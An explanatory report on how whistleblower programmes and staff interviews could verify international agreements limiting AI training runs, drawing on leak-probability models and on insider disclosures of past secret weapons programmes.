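# Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as ways to verify international AI agreements

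## What the two tools are and what they would check

Verification is how the parties to an agreement assess whether the others comply. States have used satellites, inspectors and seals to verify nuclear arms control agreements for more than fifty years. Mostly since 2023, researchers have asked how verification could work for an agreement that limits artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might cap the size of training runs, the long computations on specialised chips that produce new AI models. Most of the researchers' proposals concern the chips and the data centres that house them, but two concern the people who work on AI. A whistleblower programme gives staff a way to report violations, along with protection and sometimes payment. In interviews, officials question staff directly.

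### Why states would want to check each other

A state that restricts its own AI work while a rival secretly continues may fall behind without becoming any safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a carelessly developed AI system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that is careful with its own systems would still face terrorists helped by its rival's system, and would also have weakened its own industry.

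Poor verification also changes how the parties behave. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says it gives states less reason to fear discovery and more reason to cheat first in case the others do, and makes a state that does cheat harder to stop. This argument holds only if governments recognise weak verification as weak, and if each would rather cheat than be the only one to comply. Baker defends the first assumption by pointing to the expert scrutiny that verification systems attract. The second would not hold for any rule that a state wants to follow anyway.

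In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warning signs that are reliable and that arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Developers tend to train their largest models over several months, so a report that takes a year to reach an investigator will probably arrive after the model exists. But states will refuse any method that exposes too many of their military or commercial secrets, even if it works quickly.

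### Are the declarations true, and is anything missing?

Verification usually starts from declarations, in which each party reports on its own chips, data centres, training runs and staff. The office that checks compliance, the verification body, then has two questions about the inspected state. Are its declarations true? And has it left anything out? (The technical papers call the verification body the "Verifier" and the inspected state the "Prover".)

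Baker and colleagues split each question again. A declaration can be false, or it can honestly describe something that breaks the rules. For example, a developer might openly list a training run and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. Undeclared activity can take place on chips that the verification body knows about or on chips that it doesn't. If the body can rule out all four possibilities, the state must be complying. In practice, it has only some probability of catching each kind of cheating, and the lowest probability matters most because a state that means to cheat will look for the weakest point. If the four probabilities are 90, 90, 80 and 20 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, but the chance of catching a state that chooses well is about 20 per cent.

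Nuclear inspectors neglected the second question. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not build them, at first concentrated on the facilities that states declared. Baker recounts that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspections went on. None of the missed programmes produced a weapon before being discovered or abandoned, but the Iraqi case pushed governments to strengthen the system. Under later agreements called Additional Protocols, the IAEA can inspect nearly any location and has wide authority to interview people in a state's nuclear programme. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, though there have also been few known attempts to cheat it.

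Even false declarations are useful, because they commit the state to details that others can check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and the Syrian atomic authority stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. Interviews can help expose a false declaration in the same way, because staff who cover for it have to make their own answers consistent with it.

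### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, two states agree to cap the size of training runs. A developer in one of them declares 500 technical staff, 20 of whom work on a run that exceeds the cap and that the state has not declared. Everything the developer did declare is true. The verification body therefore has a list of 500 people. One in 25 of them would lead it to the violation, but it does not know which ones, or whether there are any.

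The body will find nothing wrong with the declared runs, however carefully it examines them. The violation falls entirely under the second question. The 20 know about the run whether it uses spare capacity in a known data centre or chips in a hidden one. A real project would also involve contractors, managers and data-centre workers, and it may eventually need fewer engineers as AI systems take over their work.

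### Three ways of learning from people

One of the 20 might decide to contact a whistleblower programme, which depends on that person's willingness to disclose. Another might have no such intention but give an interviewer an account of the past month that does not match a colleague's. Baker and colleagues distinguish the two tools by intent, since whistleblowers reveal violations on purpose while interviewees may do so without meaning to. A third route is national intelligence, in which the other state, without asking anyone's consent, recruits a source, intercepts messages or breaks into computers.

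The two tools are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Wasil and colleagues sort methods by the access they require, and they put whistleblowers under "national technical means", the methods a state can use with little or no permission from the suspected violator. They treat interviews as one part of an inspection at an AI developer, which does need permission. Baker and colleagues group both tools under personnel and treat a whistleblower programme as a formal, cooperative arrangement. They accept that a programme could run without the inspected state's cooperation, but it would then lose important features such as regular meetings with staff. Both descriptions are partly right. A foreign government can always offer an engineer money and a telephone number, but whether the engineer can safely call depends largely on what the engineer's own government allows.

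Wasil and colleagues also point out that a determined state could block its employees from contacting anyone, physically or digitally. To counter this, they propose regular in-person contact, an idea they credit to Mauricio Baker. One example is semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with room to follow up. Interviews give employees who want to talk a chance to do so, and may also catch those who lie badly.

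Intelligence gathering differs from both tools in who can do it. Baker and colleagues assign it to states rather than to an international body, because states have decades of experience and because letting an international agency spy would expose every party to a new risk. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. The drawback is that other parties may have no way to check what a national agency tells them.

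### The six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, count whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence as three of six "layers" of verification. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover all four points at which a state might cheat. One complete layer could therefore verify compliance by itself, and each further layer adds a safeguard. Their study is a working paper without formal peer review, and it deals with AI work that uses thousands of chips for months.

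| Layer | How it would work | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Fullest view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declaration | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
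| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, and declared work must add up to it | Can fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff receive the means and a reason to report, narrowly and in confidence | Simple; has precedents; ready to implement | Effect unclear: depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
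| Interviews | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Simple; has precedents | Effect unclear: depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepts and hacking | Has precedents; may need no consent | More adversarial; hard for third parties to check; effect unclear |

The technical layers need a different method for each kind of cheating, but a personnel layer can use the same method for all of them, because a person can know about a forged log as easily as about a hidden building. The personnel layers also protect the technical ones. A state that wants to defeat security features in chips needs people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or slip an altered design into a factory, and each of these people is a potential source. Another example, from Baker and colleagues, is a state that builds a data centre under water to hide it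 from satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, so the state may have to tell one of them about the project.

But the three personnel layers share a weakness. If the inspected state gives the forbidden work to a few vetted, closely watched people, there are fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer people who would lie badly in an interview and fewer sources for a foreign agency to recruit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this tactic and describe the reliability of personnel-based verification as unclear. They also call the six layers "largely independent", which is easier to accept for a technical layer and a human one than for two human layers. In the invented case, whatever keeps the 20 people loyal protects the run against all three human layers.

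### Why people come before hardware

The main reason to start with staff is that the personnel layers could be ready sooner. None of them necessarily depends on new technology, whereas Baker and colleagues list a lot of unfinished work for the technical layers. Researchers still need a way to confirm from network traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared task. The work also includes building computing centres that both sides can physically secure. Sensors with small margins of error might have to go on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much of this work is done. Their list of selected research problems includes none for the personnel layers, but some may exist, since they filtered the list and left some matters out because the research is unclassified.

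Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as "high" and estimate that each would take less than one year to design and implement. They rate a tamper-resistant module that watches an AI chip and can restrict its use as "medium", and estimate two to five years. "High" means that they know of no major technological hurdle. In giving that rating, they also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

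The rating also doesn't measure how well a method works. A developer's unchecked report of its own safety tests also gets "high" and under one year, though Scher and Thiergart note that it provides very little confidence. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, citing strong precedent, and are more hopeful about them than Baker and colleagues are. That precedent comes from other fields, and how far it applies to AI developers is an open question. Read cautiously, the two studies suggest that a verification body could have both tools running before any of the technical layers, but how often the tools would catch a violation is still uncertain.

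### From a nuclear study to a draft treaty

Staff received little attention in the early literature. Baker's 2023 study drew its main lessons from chips, and its section on human sources is two sentences long. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed whistleblowers as one of ten verification methods and mentioned interviews under another. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart listed whistleblowers and interviews separately, and by 2025 Baker and colleagues treated each as a complete layer of verification.

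*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes both tools in a draft agreement. The authors, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a halt to its development. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors could check these limits largely by tracking chips. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so the draft also restricts some research. Research leaves much less for an inspector to count, so the draft uses interviews and whistleblowers to check those restrictions. The authors concede that the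 political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have announced something far more modest. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely apart from the name of the technology. The passages on AI set no limit on its development and grant no right to check anything.

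In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was established and that the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had suggested after the summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

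Even a channel of this kind would depend on declarations. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A government that received no message would still not know whether there had been no incident, a company had kept quiet, or the other government had withheld the report.

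## Working out who would know about a violation

Staff can report only what they know, so a verification body first has to work out which of them would see each kind of cheating. Approaching everyone is impractical. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS each have around 100,000 employees, most of whom would probably never come across a violation.

### Matching violations to jobs

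Baker and colleagues list some of the employees who would have information about each kind of violation. The table below rearranges their list by job. A "cluster" is a set of AI chips that work together. "Bad declaration" covers false declarations and honest ones that describe a breach.

| Who might know | Bad declaration | Undeclared use of a known cluster | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
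| Executives, managers and officials who order or coordinate the violation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists who defeat the technical checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who manage or run the data centre | | Yes | Yes |
| Builders, and engineers who design and set up the cluster | | | Yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | | | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | | | Yes |

An empty cell doesn't mean that nobody in that role could notice the violation. For example, an accountant might notice that a known data centre is paying for more electricity than its declared work would need.

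Researchers working on a declared model could notice a false account of where the model came from or how it scored in tests. Specialists might disguise a forbidden computation as a permitted one, or find a flaw in a chip. Few people can find such flaws. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that the few groups best at attacking hardware know one another. Baker and colleagues think a verification body might be able to identify most of the leading researchers in this field and give them a chance to report. But a state may also employ specialists unknown to academics.

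A hidden cluster has the most potential witnesses, because people have to build, guard, supply and pay for it. Most of them know little about AI, and an electrician who wires a hall full of chips cannot tell whether the state has declared it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verification body ask employees to check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, or to give information that should match the declaration. For example, the electrician would only need to say which building they wired.

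In the invented case, 20 engineers work on the undeclared run, but others also know something about it. If the run uses spare capacity in a known data centre, they include the managers who ordered it and the staff who allocate the chips. If the state has built a hidden data centre, they also include builders, suppliers and accountants. Spreading the run over many small sites would make it harder for inspectors to find, but would probably require accomplices at each site.

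Violating a limit on research would leave fewer witnesses than violating a limit on training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate by Barnett that around half of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A group with eight chips needs no builders and hardly any suppliers, so the researchers may be the only people who could report it. More people would become involved later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need far more chips to find out which.

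The verification body must also check the list of staff, because a state could leave people off it or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, testing whether people know what their jobs require, and checking whether the number of people in each role is normal. The developer in the invented case declared all 500 technical staff. A more careful violator would leave the 20 off the list. The body might then notice experienced engineers who appear on old papers but have no current job.

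As a cheap addition, Scher proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. A violator would have to find signatories who would lie or who didn't know about the violation. Scher expects this measure to fail against a highly competent adversary.

### How large the teams are

The contributor lists developers published for some well-known models give a rough idea of how many people a large AI project involves. Baker and colleagues counted the names listed for three models from 2023 and 2024.

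| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers defined "contributor" differently, so the differences between their lists mean little. The lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as data-centre workers, suppliers and product staff. OpenAI's list excludes people at Microsoft, which provided the computing infrastructure for GPT-4.

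These counts are out of date, and they describe projects that had no reason to hide. A covert team could be much smaller, but it would have to recruit from a limited pool. Scher's estimates of the number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

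### The chance of at least one report

Suppose that *n* people know about a violation, and that each will report it with probability *p* while the report is still useful. Each person then stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the probability of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

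For the 20 engineers in the invented case, the chance that at least one reports is 18 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and 64 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent. With 300 people, it is 95 per cent even if *p* is 1 per cent. To reach 95 per cent with 20 people, *p* would have to be about 14 per cent.

People in different jobs will have different values of *p*, and the formula can be adjusted for this by multiplying together each person's chance of staying silent. Suppose the 20 engineers each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting, and 30 contractors who built the site each have a 3 per cent chance. Including the contractors raises the chance of at least one report from 18 to 67 per cent. The contractors could report less about the training run itself, but they could tell the verification body where to look.

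All these values of *p* are invented. Protection and rewards might raise the real one, but nobody has measured it for an AI agreement.

### What exposed secrets suggest

A widely reported attempt to estimate such a number comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) set out to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon be exposed. His model assumes that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the secret. He took three real secrets that had come out and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each did. He then calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that assumption, given how many people knew the secret and how many years it had lasted.

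| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a group of up to about 2,500 people could keep its chance of exposure below 5 per cent for five years. At the highest rate, the limit is 42 people.

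These rates are discouraging for a verification body. In the invented case, the chance that one of the 20 engineers exposes the run within a year is about 1 in 12,000 at the lowest rate and 1 in 200 at the highest. Even a *p* of 1 per cent a year is about 40 times Grimes's highest estimate.

But Grimes deliberately chose figures that make secrets look easier to keep. He counted the NSA's entire staff, although he thought far fewer people knew about PRISM. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis that was part of the scandal. Replacing 500 with 28 in his formula raises *p* to about 0.44 per cent a year, and raises the chance that one of 20 engineers exposes the run within a year from 0.5 to about 8 per cent.

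Grimes's choice of cases pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that a sample of exposed secrets leaves out those nobody has discovered, and that no one can know how many there are. Grimes accepts that this may make his rates too high, but thinks his cautious headcounts more than make up for it. Hagen also finds the three cases too different to support a common rate. For example, researchers had openly published the results of the Tuskegee study in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM.

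Hagen also raises an objection from the philosopher M Dentith that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been a conspirator. Hagen replies on Grimes's behalf that they did at least work within the institutions concerned. This gives a verification body a reason to look beyond the members of a secret project. A colleague who comes across the project and objects may be the one who reports it, so *n* should include people in a position to find out.

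Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. It allowed the probability that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula. The error does not affect groups of constant size, including those in the calculations above. Martin Robbins raised a more serious problem for verification in the discussion under nmrqip's comment. Grimes had only three values of *p*, one of them more than 50 times the other two, and Robbins saw no way to derive a general value from so little data.

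The estimate of *p* based on 28 agents is about 1,000 times Grimes's lowest estimate. None of his three cases resembles an office that invites reports and protects the people who make them, so a good programme might achieve a higher rate than any of these. Secret weapons programmes are a closer comparison, and insiders have revealed some of them. Exposure may also come too late. The quickest exposure in Grimes's table took six years, while a large training run takes months. Hagen repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed, which is probably true of a secret training run.

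### When one cause silences everyone

The formula's weakest assumption is that people decide independently whether to leak. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses a later version of Grimes's model, also treats leaks as independent events. But the same officials may have picked all the members of a secret project for their loyalty, and the same security service may be watching them.

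Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that vetting has worked so well that nobody will report, and that otherwise each person who knows about the violation independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 11 per cent if 20 people know and 57 per cent if 300 do. It cannot exceed 60 per cent, however many people know.

Past a certain point, the verification body gains little by reaching more of the same staff. It would gain more by reducing the chance that everyone stays silent. If the chance that vetting silences everyone fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of 300 people speaks up would rise from 57 to 76 per cent.

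Reaching people selected by different organisations also helps. Suppose that the engineers and the builders each have an independent 40 per cent chance of being completely silent. The chance that both groups are silent is then only 16 per cent, so the upper limit on the chance of a report rises from 60 to 84 per cent. This is the main argument for including builders, suppliers and finance staff, even though they know less. The advantage shrinks if one security service vets everybody.

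Criminal penalties could make the remaining participants harder to reach. Scher estimates that a ban on certain AI research would cut the total effort on it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The few who carried on would probably be unusually committed to the work or to the government that ordered it.

### Dividing up the work

A state can also organise a project so that each person knows only their own part (compartmentation). This lowers *n*, because fewer people know there is a violation. It also lowers *p*, because someone who has seen only a fragment will be less sure that anything is wrong, and may fear that investigators could easily trace a report to the few who knew that fragment.

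In the invented case, suppose that only 5 of the 20 engineers know that the run exceeds the cap, and the other 15 believe they are working on something the state has declared. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls from 64 to 23 per cent. If compartmentation also reduces *p* to 2 per cent, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

Governments have long experience of dividing up secret operations to limit the damage from any one leak. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners did this. Prouty also regarded some of the people involved as professional keepers of secrets, and Hagen would not assume that they are as talkative as political staff. An AI developer's engineers are not intelligence officers, but a government that took over a secret project could bring some in.

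Asking staff to check declarations partly counters compartmentation. Even if the 15 engineers do not know about a violation, they know how many chips they used and in which months. If the declaration gives different figures, any of them can expose the run by answering truthfully. To prevent this, the state has to either tell them about the violation, which raises *n* again, or write a declaration that agrees with what each of them saw. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might still achieve enough compartmentation and loyalty for every accomplice to lie.

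### Fewer people, more AI systems

All these calculations assume that AI development needs many people, but it may soon need fewer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the American developer Anthropic says its model Claude now writes most of the company's code. This is the company's own account, and it does not show that most of the staff have become unnecessary, because writing code is only part of the work and Anthropic sees itself as on a path where people keep control of the direction.

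Tests outside the companies suggest the same. One benchmark gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark's range fifteen months later. The Decoder also describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If the smaller ratio, 100 to 1, applied to a secret team, 3 people could replace 300. At a *p* of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall from 95 to 3 per cent.

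Automation would remove some kinds of witness more than others. Baker and colleagues expect that people may remain as leaders, as builders and maintenance workers in data centres, and as overseers of AI systems. A hidden cluster would therefore still have many potential witnesses, even with no human researchers. Undeclared use of a known cluster is more worrying, because it needs no construction and the only people who knew might be a few managers and the staff who run the data centre. Scher argues that forbidden research now takes both human experts and chips, but will take only chips once AI systems can do it.

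However, the people who remain might each know more. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Someone who reviews the work of many AI systems may see more of a project than an engineer who writes one part of it, which would make it harder for a state to limit what each person knows. But the state needs only a few such reviewers and can choose the most loyal people for the job.

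### Could AI systems report violations themselves?

Baker and colleagues suggest, in a footnote, that an agreement could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. These "AI whistleblowers" would replace the human whistleblowers lost to automation. In principle they could be very good witnesses, because they would do the forbidden work themselves and see its code.

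The weakness is that the inspected state could train the behaviour out or never put it in, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that this would involve additional people, any of whom might report it. That helps only if the job takes more than a few trusted engineers, and they don't estimate how many it would take. The verification body would also find it hard to check the requirement in secret projects, where it matters most, because they could use models that the state has never declared.

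Large numbers of AI systems would not make up for a shortage of human witnesses. Human colleagues differ in their loyalties, but 10,000 copies of one model have had the same training. If the state has removed that model's tendency to report violations, none of the copies is likely to report anything, so an estimate of the number of potential witnesses should count them as one. Even copies that still had this tendency would need a way to contact the verification body, and the state they were reporting on could control the network.

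## What insiders have revealed about secret weapons programmes

The idea of asking staff to report treaty violations is as old as nuclear weapons. Its supporters hoped that scientists, factory workers and ordinary citizens would expose secret arms programmes, and insiders have since exposed several. A secret AI training run would resemble these cases, which involved skilled staff, state secrecy and sometimes a treaty.

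### Inspection by the people

In March 1945, four months before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a memo for President Roosevelt on controlling such weapons after the war. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms control experts, quotes it in *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*. Szilard recalled that many Germans had been willing to tell Allied inspectors about violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German armaments after the First World War. Those who did faced public trials for espionage and heavy sentences, because the treaty had not required Germany to repeal its espionage law. Szilard wanted inspectors to be able to appeal to physicists and engineers everywhere, which he thought would require guaranteeing their families' safety.

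Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, turned the idea into a detailed proposal. He had found gaps in every method of physical inspection. For example, aircraft could not find missiles that a state had already hidden well. In one earlier case, people secretly made small arms in a leather tannery, where the smell kept inspecting officers out. But large-scale secret production needs many workers, and a single defector could reveal it. Melman estimated that producing 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate a major country, would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour.

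He called his solution "inspection by the people". The agreement would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would publicise what to look for, such as parts made to the unusual precision that missile gyroscopes need. It would also protect those who reported, if necessary by helping them move abroad.

Lewis Bohn independently developed a similar idea, which he called non-physical inspection. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes this approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places". Bohn wanted every government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors, and to publicise that law at home. A government that failed to publicise it would commit a major violation. In *Whose Nuclear Test*, Bohn (1963) considered non-physical inspection for a nuclear test ban. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of one million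 dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved wrong.

Interest in the idea faded during the Cold War, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat revived it when the war ended. He was apparently the only scientist to leave the American atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany had no viable programme. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that technical inspection that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is good enough for most weapons but not for a complete ban on nuclear ones, since a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail other states. He therefore wanted a treaty clause that made reporting a right and a duty under national law. He also wanted scientists' organisations to keep a register of their colleagues and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing.

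Rotblat was less keen on rewards, which he feared would encourage false reports. He also wanted the authority to ignore anonymous reports. Ignoring them would reduce hoaxes but also exclude people afraid to give their names, and in a closed society that could be nearly everyone with something to report.

A "Rotblat clause" was proposed for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University. Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers* notes that the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty, would protect people who report, including with a right of asylum.

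### Would closed societies produce any reports?

Melman's study included a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. It asked people whether they would tell an international office if they knew that someone in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan. Rotblat reports that across all six countries, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said yes, compared with 69 per cent of other people.

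Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, pointed out that some respondents may not have realised that "someone" in the survey question could mean their own government. It is much easier to promise to report a criminal than the state. Melman accepted that fewer people would act than said they would, but thought that even half as many would be a great help.

There was no comparable poll in the Soviet Union, and Melman doubted that one would mean much where people could not safely criticise their government. If conditions there stayed the same, he expected inspectors to get hardly any help from the public. He also warned that a government that ruled by terror could silence even people who resented the weapons they were making.

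Portnoy raised several other difficulties. Repealing secrecy laws would not protect anyone from informal punishment or from being shunned by their neighbours. A legal duty to report might also achieve little, because people who receive contradictory orders from their government tend to do nothing. Even senior Soviet officials often knew only part of what was going on. The number of potential witnesses also depends on what the agreement bans. Thousands of people would know about a secret missile force, but a small group might be able to build three or four suitcase-sized bombs.

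These objections drew replies. Portnoy cites writers who expected an autocracy to produce more informants than a democracy. He also reports that in 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let his whole population act as inspectors. Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time, but nobody tested his promise.

Rotblat took Iraq under Saddam Hussein as his hard case. If Iraq refused to join a treaty that nearly every other state had joined, the others would assume that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. The second part of this argument is weaker than the first, because a government can admit the monitors and still frighten its engineers into silence.

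### Six disclosures

Five of the six best-known disclosures concern the Soviet Union, Russia, Iraq or Iran, so they allow at least a rough test of the objection about closed societies.

| Source | Year | Work under way since | Told | What happened to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mordechai Vanunu (Israel, nuclear) | 1986 | 1958 | A British newspaper | Abduction and 18 years in prison |
| Vladimir Pasechnik (Soviet Union, biological) | 1989 | Early 1970s | British intelligence | Settled in Britain |
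| Ken Alibek (Soviet Union, biological) | 1992 | Early 1970s | American intelligence | Settled in the United States |
| Vil Mirzayanov (Soviet Union and Russia, chemical) | 1991–92 | Early 1970s | Moscow newspapers | Arrest and trial; later emigrated |
| Hussein Kamel (Iraq, several programmes) | 1995 | Mid-1980s | UN inspectors and foreign governments | Returned home and died within days |
| Unknown (Iran, the Natanz site) | 2002 | 1985 | The public, through an exile group | Unknown |

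Vanunu worked as a technician at the nuclear centre near Dimona, where Israel made plutonium for weapons. Before he left in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took 57 photographs of the areas he could enter. He gave them to *The Sunday Times* in London and said that the plant produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year and that each weapon needed about 4. Although he had never worked on weapon components, experts could estimate from his account that Israel had enough plutonium for about 150 weapons.

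The newspaper spent weeks checking his story with weapons specialists. By one account, the freelance journalist who put Vanunu in touch with the paper had already offered to help the Israeli consulate find a "traitor". Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Italy, drugged him and took him to Israel before the article appeared. He spent more than 11 of his 18 years in prison in solitary confinement, and Israel still does not let him leave the country. Hundreds of other people worked at the centre, but none publicly joined him. Israel's nuclear weapons were already an open secret. *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* points out that they violated no agreement, because Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

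The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then violated it by expanding its work on such weapons, much of it in Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to do civilian research. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a visit to France in 1989 and told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western governments had suspected. Britain and the United States complained privately to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts toured several sites in January 1991. Officials continued to deny the programme until 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted it.

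Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States that year and described the programme in more detail. According to *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*, he learned after joining in 1975 that the work violated the Convention. He also heard that the United States had its own secret programme, so he had no difficulty doing the work, which he found technically interesting. He would have learned little from a legal duty to report, and he would have had nowhere to report because the Convention had no inspectorate.

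By a common estimate, Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people. If Pasechnik and Alibek were the only two to report in about 18 years, the rate is just under 4 reports per million people per year, close to the lowest rate in Grimes's table. Many of the 30,000 probably did not know what their work was for, so the rate among those who did was higher. Even so, the share who reported was far below the majorities who told pollsters in 1958 that they would.

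**Mirzayanov** was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents now known as Novichok. Part of his job was to prevent foreign intelligence services from detecting the work. In 1991 and 1992 he revealed in Moscow newspapers that the institute was still developing new chemical weapons while the government was promising to give them up. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and charged him with disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994. He could not have relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not open for signature until January 1993.

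His disclosure had little effect on the treaty. The Convention bans all chemical weapons and also lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Its members did not add the Novichok agents to the list until 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years. The month before, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel fled, but before the inspectors had questioned him, officials admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. They also led the inspectors to a huge store of documents on Kamel's farm, which they said he had hidden. The government could not know what Kamel would say, so it was safer to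 confess first.

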